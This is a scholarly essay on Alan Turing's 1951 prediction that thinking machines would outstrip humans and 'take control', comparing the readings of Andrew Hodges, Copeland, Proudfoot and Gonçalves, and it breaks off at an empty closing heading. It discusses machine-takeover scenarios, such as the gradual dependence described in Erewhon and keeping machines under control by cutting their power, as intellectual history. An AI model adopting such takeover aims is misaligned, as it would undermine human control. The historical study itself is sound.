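# Andrew Hodges on Turing's prediction that machines would outstrip humans and take control

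## What did Turing say in 1951 about machines taking control?

About 1951 Alan Turing (1912–1954) ended a talk to the '51 Society in Manchester by saying that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The talk was called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (the Heretical Theory lecture). Turing was an English mathematician and a founder of computer science and artificial intelligence. In 1936 he described the universal machine, a single machine that can carry out any definite step-by-step procedure, given the right program. He broke German naval codes during the Second World War, and from 1948 he worked at the University of Manchester, where engineers had just built one of the first electronic computers.

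Andrew Hodges, a mathematician, published the standard biography of Turing, *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, in 1983. He was a tutorial fellow at Wadham College, Oxford, when the Royal Society announced his lecture *Alan Turing* (2012). Hodges also wrote a shorter biography, *Alan Turing*, which he says serves as a summary of the longer one.

### From a slogan to a machine that learns

The philosopher Jack Copeland (2004) prints the lecture in full in *The Essential Turing*. Turing argues against the slogan "You cannot make a machine to think for you", and begins by explaining why people believe it. The machines they know do one job repeatedly, quickly and reliably. Turing says that this evidence is not enough for a logician, because in theory there are machines that come close to thinking, for instance by checking proofs in a formal system of mathematics. Such a machine may run for ever on a formula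 that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Turing does not see this as an embarrassment, because mathematicians had by then spent hundreds of years on Fermat's last theorem without settling it.

A subtler objection comes from Gödel's theorem of 1931. It holds that any machine will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer. Turing replies by allowing the machine in his lecture to make mistakes. Mathematicians make them too, and he thinks that they must, because the risk of error comes with the power of "sometimes hitting upon an entirely new method". As Copeland points out, Turing had already observed in 1948 that the objection only works against a machine that may never give a wrong answer, and that intelligence does not require this. The machine in the lecture would sometimes blunder, sometimes produce something new and interesting, and on the whole deserve about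 as much attention as a person does. Turing admits that he cannot make this exact. Requiring the machine to print every true statement eventually would not work, because a machine that printed all possible statements would meet the requirement even though its verdicts would be worthless.

The test has to be how the machine reacts to circumstances. Someone could build a machine elaborate enough to do well on any given range of tests, but it would give itself away by repeating the same mistake despite correction. The machine therefore needs to learn. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) had already proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, and the child machine, a simple machine that becomes intelligent by being taught. Much of the lecture sketches how a child machine might work inside.

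A builder could cheat by arranging the machine's experiences so that they assembled a structure he had planned all along, which Turing thinks nearly as bad as hiding a man inside. Turing therefore splits the work between two people. A competent schoolmaster, who is not allowed detailed knowledge of the mechanism, does all the teaching, through a typewriter and through games such as chess, Go and perhaps bridge. The mechanic who built the machine keeps it running. If he suspects a fault, he may return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from that point, but he may not teach. Turing would not apply these rules during early experiments, since their only purpose is to check the mechanic's honesty.

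The machine's memory is a chronological list of every statement made to it or by it, and every move and card played. Turing also gives it "indexes of experiences". One might list words with the times they were used, and another the patterns of pieces that had come up on parts of a Go board. When the machine has to make a choice, it looks up the features of its situation, finds what it did in similar ones and how that turned out, and chooses accordingly. Suppose a pattern on the Go board has come up three times, and the same reply did well twice and badly once. Turing's first rule for such conflicts is a crude majority vote, so the machine plays the reply again. Later it might study the record of its own choices and work out a better rule. Later still, its memory might include parts of its own past configurations, so that it "would begin to remember what its thoughts had been".

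This works only if some outcomes count as good, so Turing gives the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Conditions that regularly accompany pleasure become desirable to the machine in their own right, and those that accompany pain become undesirable. Eventually a few angry words from the schoolmaster have the same effect as the cane.

Finally, Turing gives each machine a tape of random digits, 0 and 1 in equal quantities, which enter into its choices. He says an experimenter could control a machine's development "to some extent" by replacing some of these digits with his own. If he does this at ten places, each a choice between two options, and the machine develops well, a machine left to its random tape has a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024, of making the same ten choices. About one unfixed machine in 1,024 would therefore develop as far by luck. Turing adds "or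 more", presumably because other lucky sequences could work as well. By fixing ten digits, the experimenter gets from one machine what he would otherwise have to look for among about a thousand, and with twenty digits, among about a million. Turing warns that the figure is loose, because "degree of development" is a subjective idea and the fixed machine may also have had good luck in its other choices.

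### The closing paragraph

After describing the machine, Turing asks what would happen if people built it. He assumes "for the sake of argument" that such machines are "a genuine possibility", and everything that follows, including the sentence about control, depends on that assumption. He was not neutral about it, since he had argued throughout the lecture that such machines could be built.

Turing expects opposition of the kind that Galileo met from the Church, and opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. Job losses also worried the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. On 30 April 1951, as Jones (2016) recounts in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, a history of early BBC talks on machine intelligence, Wiener warned listeners of factories that would make a few people rich and leave their former workers with nothing. Turing is discussing intellectuals rather than factory workers,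 and he is less sympathetic. He says the intellectuals are probably mistaken, because they will have plenty to do trying to keep their intelligence up to the standard of the machines.

This is a joke at their expense, and Turing explains it with his first large claim. They will be busy because, once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He says that this "seems probable" but doesn't estimate how fast a machine would learn, and his account of the indexes doesn't provide an estimate either. For all the lecture shows, a machine taught by a human schoolmaster might learn at a schoolboy's pace.

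Turing then supports the prediction by saying that there would be no question of the machines dying, and that they could converse with each other "to sharpen their wits". Both remarks have some basis in the design. The mechanic can put a machine back into an earlier state, so a breakdown need not destroy what it has learned, and a machine that reads and types English can exchange messages with another one. Machines could then accumulate experience for longer than a human life and share it with each other. But people also teach each other, and books outlive their authors, so the machines' advantage is one of degree. That advantage makes it plausible that machines that had reached the human level would go past it, but gives little reason to think that they would do so quickly.

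The argument is weakest at the "therefore" in Turing's last sentence. He concludes that machines would take control because they would be cleverer than people, would not die and could talk to each other, but he states no premise that connects intelligence with power. The machine's aims depend on how the schoolmaster has used the two keys, and Turing does not include ruling among them. He also does not discuss whether people would resist, consent or even notice.

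"We should have to expect" is the older British way of saying "we would have to expect", so Turing is making a forecast, though readers today could easily mistake it for a recommendation. He gives no date, saying only "at some stage". "It would not take long" refers to the time after machines start thinking, not the time after 1951.

### What happens in *Erewhon*

Turing refers his audience to *Erewhon*, a satirical novel by the English writer Samuel Butler, for how machines would take control. The novel came out anonymously in 1872 and grew out of letters Butler had sent to a New Zealand newspaper, according to History of Information's *In his Novel "Erewhon" Samuel Butler Describes Artificial Consciousness*. Turing had listed the relevant chapters, 23 to 25, in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, though he dated the book 1865.

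Butler's narrator visits a country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machines, and those three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", give the treatise that persuaded them. Its author argues from evolution. Consciousness arose on an earth that once had none, so machines that lack it now may develop it later, and they have changed far faster than any animal or plant. He dismisses the objection that machines can't reproduce without help, since red clover also needs bees to reproduce. His main point is that people already depend on machines. They spend their lives feeding and tending engines, and would die out within weeks if every machine vanished. Machines are therefore changing from servants into masters, too gradually for people to notice. They will probably treat their human dependants well, as a farmer treats useful livestock, and most people will not mind. A rival writer in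 the novel replies that machines are only extra limbs of the human body. He loses the argument, and the Erewhonians get rid of every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

If Turing meant the reference exactly, "control" in the lecture means a growing dependence that would be too harmful to end, rather than an uprising. That would partly support his "therefore". But the parallel is loose. Butler's fictional author worries about steam engines, which gain control by being useful and need no intelligence, while Turing's machines get ahead by thinking. The machines in *Erewhon* also never take control. One character describes the prospect, and his readers act in time to prevent it.

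### The May 1951 broadcast

Turing returned to the subject, or perhaps first raised it, in a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, a highbrow radio network. "Can Digital Computers Think?" aired on 15 May 1951 and was repeated on 3 July. In its listing for the repeat, *Automatic Calculating Machines*, the BBC introduced him as the man who had proposed a "universal" computing machine in 1936. The talk was part of a series in which five British computer pioneers described their work. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the typical audience for a Third Programme broadcast at about 90,000 in 1949, and finds that the speakers other than Turing repeatedly assured listeners that they were not building electronic brains.

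For most of his talk, Turing argued from universality. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other calculating machine. If the brain is a machine of that kind (Turing added a caveat about quantum mechanics), a suitable program would make the computer behave like a brain. He thought this might take a computer at least a hundred times as large as Manchester's, and he conceded that nobody yet knew how to write the program.

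The warning comes near the end, when Turing turns from rational objections to irrational ones. He says many people reject the idea of a thinking machine simply because they dislike it, and he grants that it has unpleasant features. A machine that can think might think better than we do. Even if people could keep it under control, perhaps by cutting its power at well-chosen times, Turing thinks that humanity would feel "greatly humbled". He compares this to the possibility that the pig or the rat might overtake us, which nobody worries about because people have lived with both for so long without either growing much cleverer. Turing thinks the danger from machines is nearer. If it comes at all, he says, it will almost certainly come "within the next millennium", which is "remote but not astronomically remote" and can reasonably give us anxiety.

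Turing did not say in the broadcast that machines would take control. He said only that a thinking machine "might" surpass its makers, and that even if people stayed in control, their pride would suffer. Speakers on this subject usually ended with some comfort, such as a human trait that no machine could copy, but Turing told his listeners that he had none to give.

Turing's estimates of a thousand years in one talk and "not long" in the other are compatible because they refer to different periods. The thousand years start in 1951 and cover the entire wait, including the unknown time before anyone works out how to program a thinking machine. The lecture's "not long" starts only after that. Someone who held both views would expect a long delay and then a rapid change.

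### The text, the date and the occasion

Turing did not publish his lecture *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951) himself. The archive at King's College, Cambridge, holds two typed versions in one file and another typescript in a second. The archivists date both files only as "c. 1951". His mother, Sara Turing, included the text, with some errors, in her 1959 biography of him. *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in 1996, and Copeland's version appeared in 1999 and again in *The Essential Turing* in 2004.

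The meaning of one sentence in the closing paragraph depends on which words an editor accepts. In Copeland's version, the intellectuals will be busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", followed by the phrase about keeping up. The quoted words are handwritten in the typescript Copeland followed, with a marginal note that they come from Turing's own typescript. If an editor left them out, the sentence would describe people racing to match the machines. Including them suits the rest of the paragraph better, because people are then struggling to follow machines that have already moved ahead.

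Sources disagree about whether the talk was a BBC broadcast. Copeland places it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service programme produced in Manchester, in which a guest gave a talk and a panel then debated it. His source is a June 2001 interview, half a century after the event, with the mathematician Peter Hilton, a regular panellist. Copeland seems to have changed his mind, since he printed the talk in 1999 under the title "A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing". Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, also treats the talk as a BBC broadcast. Hodges calls it a lecture and counts it separately from the broadcasts.

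The archivists' catalogue supports Hodges. It lists this text as a lecture given to the society, but Turing's *Can digital computers think?* (1951) as a talk broadcast on the Third Programme. It also lists *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (January 1952), by Newman, Turing and colleagues, as a broadcast discussion. Sara Turing, in the chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012 edition), calls the talk of 15 May her son's first broadcast and next mentions the one of January 1952. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* also says he recorded two talks, but both were for the Third Programme, so that count has no bearing on a Home Service show.

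In Copeland's favour, the society was certainly on the radio. *National Superiority and Inferiority* (1958), a 45-minute discussion on the BBC Home Service in the north of England, went out in a series called *The Fifty-One Society*. Copeland also prints the lecture with the BBC's permission, which would be odd if the BBC had not been involved. The two descriptions may well fit the same event, a lecture to a society that held its discussions on the radio. But Copeland gives no transmission date, and the 1958 series does not prove that the BBC broadcast this particular talk. If it did, and if Sara Turing was right about which broadcast came first, Turing's listeners heard about the pig and the rat before his prediction that the machines would take control.

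## How does Andrew Hodges present and interpret these remarks?

Hodges takes Turing's belief in thinking machines seriously and accepts that, if it is true, machines will surpass people. He says much less about machines taking control. In *The Turing Test, 1950*, part of the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook on his website, he lists the Heretical Theory lecture among the later texts with "further points of interest" on artificial intelligence, but he doesn't quote its last sentence. His *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on Turing discusses the May 1951 broadcast but not the lecture. The same is true of a shorter encyclopaedia entry, *Turing* (2002), and of *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, an essay he wrote in 2002 and published in 2008.

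Hodges returns to the broadcast in his 2016 Strachey Lecture at the University of Oxford, mainly to describe its effect on one listener, Christopher Strachey, a mathematics master at Harrow School. Strachey wrote to Turing and later became the founding figure of computer science at Oxford. Hodges doesn't mention the pig and the rat in the lecture.

The 1951 sentence that Hodges returns to most often is about quantum mechanics. It bears on the prediction of control only indirectly, by putting a condition on that prediction. Hodges changed his view of the sentence after the biography came out, but he has kept the book's main text as it was in 1983. His revised view appears in his lectures, his encyclopaedia entries and the running update to the book on his website.

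### A willing heretic

In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson lectured against the idea of a mechanical mind. Turing answered in *The Times* that research at Manchester would try to find out how far the machine "could think for itself". On the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, Hodges points out that this was never the laboratory's official purpose, and that Turing's senior colleagues would not have said it. He describes Turing as "entirely willing to be the revolutionary" and happy to call himself a heretic. In the Stanford entry, he explains that the heresy was against believers in "minds or souls beyond material description". On this account, Turing's lecture title was a joke, but it also meant that he held an unpopular theory and knew who would object to it.

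Hodges (2000) argues in *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose* that Turing came to the theory during the war. Turing's 1936 work covered only what a mind does when it follows a rule, and in 1938 he still wrote of an "intuition" by which mathematicians see truths that a given set of rules cannot prove. He then went to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where mechanical methods did better than human guesswork. Hodges thinks that by about 1941 this had persuaded Turing that originality must also come from computable processes, but ones so complex that they seem to follow no rule. If so, Turing had seen machinery overtake human judgement in one field ten years before he predicted that it would do so in general. But Hodges infers the date from scattered hints, and he had earlier put the change in 1936.

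From there, the argument that machines can match people is Turing's argument from universality in the broadcast. Hodges calls it "the fundamental argument", and in his 2002 entry he adds that more complex procedures need only enough storage and speed, not more complex machines. It is then natural to expect machines to surpass people, because engineers can keep adding storage and speed, and the argument gives no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

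Hodges also credits the 1950 paper with the idea that machine intelligence "could take off" once it reached a "critical mass". He writes that the "logical consequence of this thesis" is that machines would surpass human abilities as well as match them. In the paper, Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile sets off a disturbance that dies away, and similarly, a new idea produces on average less than one further idea in most minds. In a pile above the critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing asked whether a machine could respond to ideas in this way, and left the question open. "Take off" is therefore somewhat stronger than what the paper says, though it fits the lecture, where Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip us. Hodges's "logical consequence" concerns only ability. He does not say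 that machines which surpassed people would rule them, which is the step missing from Turing's "therefore".

Hodges doesn't think Turing was certain, either. He says Turing saw machine intelligence as "an important conjecture, to guide future research", not as a dogma. This follows Turing's own remark in 1950 that conjectures do no harm as long as scientists make clear which of their statements they have proved. Hodges is more critical of the paper in the Stanford entry, where he finds that Turing put forward his central claim, that computable processes are enough to explain the mind, "more as a hypothesis, even a manifesto" than as something he had argued in detail.

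In the biography's 2014 preface, and again in *Update to Alan Turing*, Hodges tells a story that shows Turing in a less combative mood. In 1951 Turing used to go running with Alan Garner, a seventeen-year-old who later became a novelist, and he asked Garner whether intelligent machinery was possible. Garner ran on in silence for ten minutes and then said no, and Turing did not argue.

Hodges thinks Turing's jokes don't show that he wasn't serious. In the 2016 lecture, he describes a "mixture of dead seriousness and humour" in Turing's response to his 1952 prosecution for a sexual relationship with a man. Turing said the trial gave him an agreeable feeling of irresponsibility, like being back at school. Hodges adds that the mixture was the same "as in the scientific writing". This remark is about Turing's manner in general, and it would be a stretch to read it as Hodges's judgment of Turing's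 sentence about machines taking control.

In the Stanford entry, Hodges also sees "a certain lack of seriousness" in the imitation game, because the machine has to deceive people and Turing does not ask whether it does so consciously or why it would want to. Turing likewise predicts that machines will take control without saying why they would want to.

### Thinking and living

In his biography of Turing, Hodges read the 1950 paper in light of what he took to be Turing's own doubts about artificial intelligence. He recalls on the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook that these doubts centred on "where to draw a line between thinking and living". The imitation game was Turing's attempt to draw that line, since a typed conversation excludes looks, voice and physical skill. Hodges thinks Turing knew how hard it was to separate intelligence from the rest of human life, since Turing also described robots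 with sense organs and wondered whether a machine could enjoy strawberries and cream. It is not obvious that a machine without a body could talk convincingly about such things.

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who reviewed Hodges's biography for the London Review of Books, explains that Turing left out some of the causes and effects of thinking by defining it without feeling and willing, since the same brain does all three.

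Turing's prediction covers both sides of this distinction. Outstripping people at chess or mathematics takes only thinking, but taking control seems to require having wants and acting on them, which is closer to living. The machine in the Heretical Theory lecture has the beginnings of wants, because it has two keys for pleasure and pain, but Turing gave it those keys so that a schoolmaster could teach it. If he doubted that thinking and living could be separated so neatly, he had reason to be less sure that machines would take control than that they would outstrip people intellectually, though he gave no sign of this in the lecture.

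### The quantum caveat

Hodges's later work raises a different main doubt, which is whether a computer can do everything the brain does. He says that his short book of 1997, *Turing, a natural philosopher*, owes more to Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist who argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that the brain does something no computer can do. Penrose had supervised Hodges's research in physics, and the two stayed close. Hodges says that in 1983 he did not know Penrose would link Turing's ideas on computability to physics. In the biography, he treated Turing's mention of quantum mechanics in the May 1951 broadcast as an echo of what Turing had read twenty years before, but he now thinks the mention needs more serious analysis.

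Turing's argument in the broadcast depends on the brain being a machine that a computer can imitate. In 1950, when Hodges thinks Turing was at his most confident, Turing had treated this as a fairly safe assumption. The nervous system works continuously and a digital computer works in separate steps, but Turing held that the computer could approximate the nervous system as closely as anyone liked. In the broadcast he added the condition that the behaviour of the machine to be imitated must be "in principle predictable by calculation". He told his listeners that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes such prediction impossible.

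Hodges then asks where in quantum mechanics the unpredictability comes from. In the version set out by the mathematician John von Neumann, which Turing had studied at Cambridge, a physical system can change in two ways. Left alone, it follows Schrödinger's equation, and anyone who knows its present state can calculate its later ones. When someone measures it, it jumps into one of several possible states, and the theory gives only the probability of each. Physicists call this jump reduction, and they have no agreed account of how or when it occurs. Since Schrödinger's equation is predictable, Hodges concludes that Turing must have been referring to reduction. If the brain's behaviour depends on reduction, nobody can calculate what a given brain will do next, and Turing's argument that a computer could imitate it is incomplete.

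Hodges connects this with the physics Turing took up near the end of his life. Turing wrote to Robin Gandy, a logician and his former student, that he was working on a new version of quantum mechanics but that "it won't really work". After Turing's death, Gandy described a puzzle they had discussed. Suppose a system starts in a definite state and someone checks N times a second whether it is still in that state. The chance that it has left is roughly proportional to 1/N² in each interval, and so to 1/N over the whole second. As N grows, this chance approaches zero, so under continual observation the system never changes. Gandy thought the puzzle at least showed that the usual presentation of quantum theory was inadequate.

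Penrose holds that reduction involves something no computer could carry out, and that people rely on it when they see mathematical truths beyond a given set of rules. If he is right, no program will ever match human understanding. Hodges does not attribute this view to Turing, and thinks Turing more probably wanted the opposite, a theory that would make reduction predictable and close the gap in his own argument. But he argues that Turing's broadcast touched on both of the problems that Penrose later joined together, reduction and Gödel's theorem. Hodges finds Turing less assertive about Gödel's theorem in May 1951 than in 1950, and suspects that Turing "was never completely sure" he had dealt with it.

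The caveat weakens the prediction of control less than it might seem to. Randomness in the brain alone would not keep people ahead of machines. A computer with a supply of random digits, like the machine in the Heretical Theory lecture, couldn't predict what a particular brain will do, but it could behave as a brain of that kind might, with the same probabilities. That is enough for a machine to be as clever as a person. The caveat would block the prediction only if the brain did something useful that is neither computable nor random, as Penrose claims, and his claim goes well beyond Turing's sentence. Even then, machines might overtake people without imitating the brain, as the codebreaking machines did.

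In the lecture, Turing predicted that machines would take control and did not mention quantum mechanics. He raised that caveat in the broadcast, where he did not make the prediction. Since the order of the two talks is uncertain, the caveat can't show that he had changed his mind about the prediction.

### The dispute with Copeland over oracles

Jack Copeland, who edited both talks, also drew attention to the sentence about Eddington, as Hodges acknowledges, but the two disagree about what lay behind it. In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing had imagined an "oracle" that supplies answers no program can work out, such as whether any given program will go on printing digits for ever. According to Hodges, Copeland treats the oracle as a possible component of a new kind of machine and connects it with Turing's remarks about randomness and unpredictability. The connection has a mathematical basis,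 because all programs can be put in a numbered list but there are too many infinite sequences of digits to list this way. A sequence produced by pure chance will therefore almost certainly match no program's output, and in that sense a truly random source does something uncomputable.

Hodges replies that Turing never made the connection. Turing wrote in the thesis that the oracle "cannot be a machine", and he did not mention oracles in his post-war writing on minds and machines. His example of random digits was the digits of π, which a program can calculate. In the broadcast he named Eddington, so his worry was about physics. Copeland and his colleague Diane Proudfoot have also invoked Turing to support a search for a physical oracle, which would work by measuring some quantity to infinite precision. Hodges thinks this reverses Turing's question, which was whether machines could do as much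 as minds. Turing never suggested that a machine's basic operations might include steps that no unaided person could perform. The machines that outstrip people in the lecture do so by learning from experience.

Hodges's explanation of the sentence is more convincing because it relies on what Turing mentioned. His account of what Turing hoped to do about the problem is a guess, as he admits with his "probably". The dispute would matter for the prediction if the brain turned out to do something uncomputable. Engineers might then build the same power into a machine, if oracles could be parts of machines, and people would be no safer. But if Hodges is right, Turing had no such machine in mind, and his argument for the prediction would fail.

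### Shelley and Frankenstein

In December 1954, six months after Turing's death, Jefferson wrote to Turing's mother that her son had been childlike, unconventional and "a sort of scientific Shelley", after the radical Romantic poet Percy Bysshe Shelley. In the biography, as Gonçalves quotes it, Hodges calls this description apt and compares the two men's untidiness and shrill voices. But he adds that Turing stayed in respectable society, which Shelley had stormed out of, and that an English habit of joking and putting up with things "muted" what Turing had in common with the poet. Later in the book Hodges writes that there was also a Frankenstein in Turing, "the proud irresponsibility of pure science, concentrated in a single person". In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Frankenstein is the scientist who brings a creature to life and then abandons it in horror.

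Gonçalves objects to both comparisons. He thinks that Hodges, following Jefferson, tends to make Turing look like a child, and that "muted" is the wrong word for a man who aired his views on the BBC and in *The Times*. He adds that the charge of irresponsibility came from Turing's opponents. In June 1949 Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to *The Times* urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme, and the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays later hinted that Turing was a "mechanical necromancer". Gonçalves also thinks the parallel with the novel fails because Turing wanted his machines to have a long education and said openly what he expected of them.

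Gonçalves is right about "muted", and Hodges's own description of a willing revolutionary fits the evidence better. The complaint about childishness is weaker. The word was Jefferson's, and Hodges also compares Turing to Tolstoy, Nietzsche and the socialist writer Edward Carpenter, which doesn't suggest that he saw Turing as a child. Gonçalves also grants that the portrait has many sides. Hampshire, reviewing the book when it was new, called it a study of "an intellectual hero" and saw in it a man of "uncompromising integrity".

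The Frankenstein passage is harder to settle. Hodges leads up to it by citing Lyn Newman, the wife of Turing's colleague Max Newman. She saw Turing as an alchemist from the days before science had titles and patrons. Hodges is writing about the danger of pure science, and he doesn't mention thinking machines in the lines that Gonçalves quotes. Gonçalves's point about educating machines is correct, but it answers a charge that Hodges doesn't make there. As a comment on the Heretical Theory lecture, "irresponsibility" would be half right. Unlike Frankenstein, who worked in secret, Turing told people he thought machines would take control, but he didn't suggest that anyone should do anything about it.

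## Do other scholars think Turing meant the prediction seriously?

Copeland calls Turing's vision of the future "comic-strip stuff". In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads it as "gentle mockery" of people who feared the machines, though with "a serious edge". Gonçalves reads it as satire of intellectuals who were protecting their position.

Neither Hodges nor these other scholars doubt that Turing believed intelligent machines were possible. But taking the prediction seriously could mean accepting any of three claims: that such machines are possible, that they would take control, or that this would be bad. Turing could have been sure that machines would think but joking about their taking control, or he could have expected them to take control and not minded.

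### What Turing had said since 1947

Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951, and concludes that the 1951 remarks were not a passing joke. The earlier texts mostly support him, though they discuss rivalry between machines and humans more than machines taking control.

In February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, the computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. He divided the people who would work with it into masters, who write its programs, and servants, who feed it punched cards and repair it. He said the machine would in time take over from both. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters would lose their work one technique at a time, as each became routine enough to program. Turing thought the masters might resist by surrounding their work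 with mystery and "well chosen gibberish", a reaction he called "a very real danger".

The danger in this passage comes from people who obstruct the machines. But the passage is also the closest Turing came to explaining how machines could gain control, which he did not explain in the Heretical Theory lecture. The masters decide how the computer does its work, so a computer that replaced them would direct itself. It would not choose its own purposes. Earlier in the same lecture, Turing described customers bringing the machine its problems, and he did not suggest that it would replace them.

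Turing's 1948 report for the laboratory, "Intelligent Machinery", begins with five reasons why people reject the idea of intelligent machines. One is unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals. Turing thought this was as common among intellectuals as among others, and remarked that intellectuals "have more to lose". He compared the prospect to being superseded by another animal species, which he called almost as disagreeable and undeniably possible in theory. The pig and the rat in the May 1951 broadcast are a livelier version of this comparison. He first made it in a technical report to his employers, so it was more than a joke for the radio.

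Another of the five reasons is a religious belief that building such machines would be "a sort of Promethean irreverence", like stealing fire from the gods. Turing dismissed both this and the fear of rivals as "purely emotional" and said they did not need refuting. Gonçalves quotes the dismissal but not what Turing said next, which was that as far as such arguments influence us, "we are bound to be left feeling rather uneasy about the whole project". Turing added that nobody could ignore them completely, because the idea of intelligence is itself emotional rather than mathematical. He conceded only a little here, but he did not regard the unease as merely stupid.

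The best-known joke dates from June 1949. Jefferson had said no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing told *The Times* he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He would not make an exception for sonnets, though he thought the comparison slightly unfair, since "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine".

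The *British Medical Journal* printed Jefferson's lecture with an editorial that mentioned the sonnet remark and concluded that Turing probably did not mean it "to be taken too seriously". In the same issue, Max Newman tried to calm the dispute by asking, more modestly, whether machines could imitate anything that deserved to be called thought, and if so how much. He suggested starting with mathematics. Turing stayed with poetry in his 1950 paper, where he imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its own sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Along with the joke, Turing made a serious argument by asking what Jefferson would say about a machine that could keep this up.

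Illtyd Trethowan, the monk who wrote to *The Times* against Turing's programme that month, also warned that machines might be hostile and mentioned "Butler's Erewhonians". Turing had not yet cited *Erewhon* himself. He had been fond of the book since his teens, according to his mother, so his reference to it need not have come from Trethowan. Still, he may have enjoyed agreeing with his opponents when he ended the lecture by saying that machines would take control as in *Erewhon*.

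In the 1950 paper, Turing recast the fear of rivals as the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He said that this affects "most of us who think about it at all", and intellectuals especially, because they value thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think the argument needed refuting and wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate", perhaps from the transmigration of souls.

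Turing was making fun of the bad inference that something must be impossible because it would be dreadful. He could do that without saying whether the outcome would be dreadful, and he didn't say. At the end of the paper he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but that doesn't mean he hoped they would take control.

Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and former student, remembered the 1950 paper as "propaganda" more than as a deep contribution to philosophy. According to his recollection, which Copeland quotes from a 1996 book, Turing wanted to persuade philosophers, mathematicians and scientists that computers could behave intelligently. He wrote the paper quickly and read parts aloud to Gandy "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". More recently, the science writer Philip Ball complained in *Was the Turing test always meaningless*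 that films and popular accounts portray Turing as humourless, which he thinks helps explain why people misread the paper.

People rarely write propaganda for something they don't believe, so Gandy's memory is good evidence that Turing thought intelligent machines were possible. It is also a reason not to rely too heavily on any single phrase, because propagandists choose phrases for their effect. It offers little evidence about whether Turing expected machines to take control, since Gandy was describing the 1950 paper more than forty years later, and Turing did not predict a takeover in that paper.

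### Copeland's "comic-strip stuff"

Copeland's remark sounds more dismissive by itself than in context. At the end of his introduction to the Heretical Theory lecture, he calls the vision of computers that outstrip us and take control "now hackneyed" and grants that "no doubt this is comic-strip stuff". But in the next sentence he says that these images show Turing's "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were tiny and could manage only the simplest tasks.

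Gonçalves stops quoting Copeland just before "Nevertheless" and unfairly takes him to be suggesting that Turing's remarks are childish comedy. Copeland describes how Turing's prediction looks to a reader in 2004, after decades of films and comics about robot takeovers, and does not say that Turing was joking. Gonçalves is right, though, that Copeland passes over the subject very quickly. Copeland also says that there is "more of the same" in the broadcast, although Turing did not predict there that machines would take control.

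Copeland's view is therefore close to Hodges's. Both take Turing's belief in intelligent machines very seriously, but neither works out whether Turing really expected them to take control or would have regretted it. Copeland's phrase "comic-strip stuff" suggests that he himself found the takeover hard to take seriously, though, and Hodges makes no comparable remark.

### Proudfoot's "gentle mockery"

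Proudfoot begins her case with newspapers of the 1940s, which warned that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". In a later post for Oxford University Press, *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she adds that the press found a pilot model of Turing's computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Turing clearly had a panic to mock, and the idea of a takeover was already a cliché when he used it.

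In the 2018 post, Proudfoot argues that Turing was satirising both optimists and pessimists. She reads the machine-written sonnet as mocking the optimists, and the machines that never die and sharpen their wits on each other as mocking the pessimists. In her view, he cited *Erewhon* to signal irony. Her 2015 article also identifies a serious point, that a takeover would leave us "greatly humbled" as a species, a lesson that Turing "seemed almost to welcome".

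Her quotations are accurate, but she combines remarks Turing made on different occasions. In the 2015 article she seems to present the pig and the rat as his dry answer to the press outcry over the *Times* interview, which took place almost two years before the broadcast. In the 2018 post she links the reference to *Erewhon* with the pig and the rat, but Turing mentioned Butler in the lecture and not in the broadcast, so even if he meant the reference ironically, the broadcast's listeners didn't hear it.

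In both pieces she also quotes Turing's description of the danger as "remote" but leaves out the end of the sentence, where he concludes that it "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". If Turing had only been mocking the fear, he would hardly have told his listeners that it was reasonable.

Proudfoot is right about Turing's tone in these passages but, I think, wrong about whom he was teasing. He mainly mocked people who refused to believe in thinking machines because they disliked the idea, whereas readers frightened by the newspapers believed in the machines too readily.

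Proudfoot argues that Turing believed machines could think, did not sincerely predict that they would take control, and saw some good in humans being humbled. She disagrees with Hodges not only about control but also about machines surpassing human abilities. Hodges treats this as a logical consequence of Turing's theory, whereas Proudfoot considers Turing's remarks about machines soon outstripping us part of the joke.

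### Gonçalves's satire with a point

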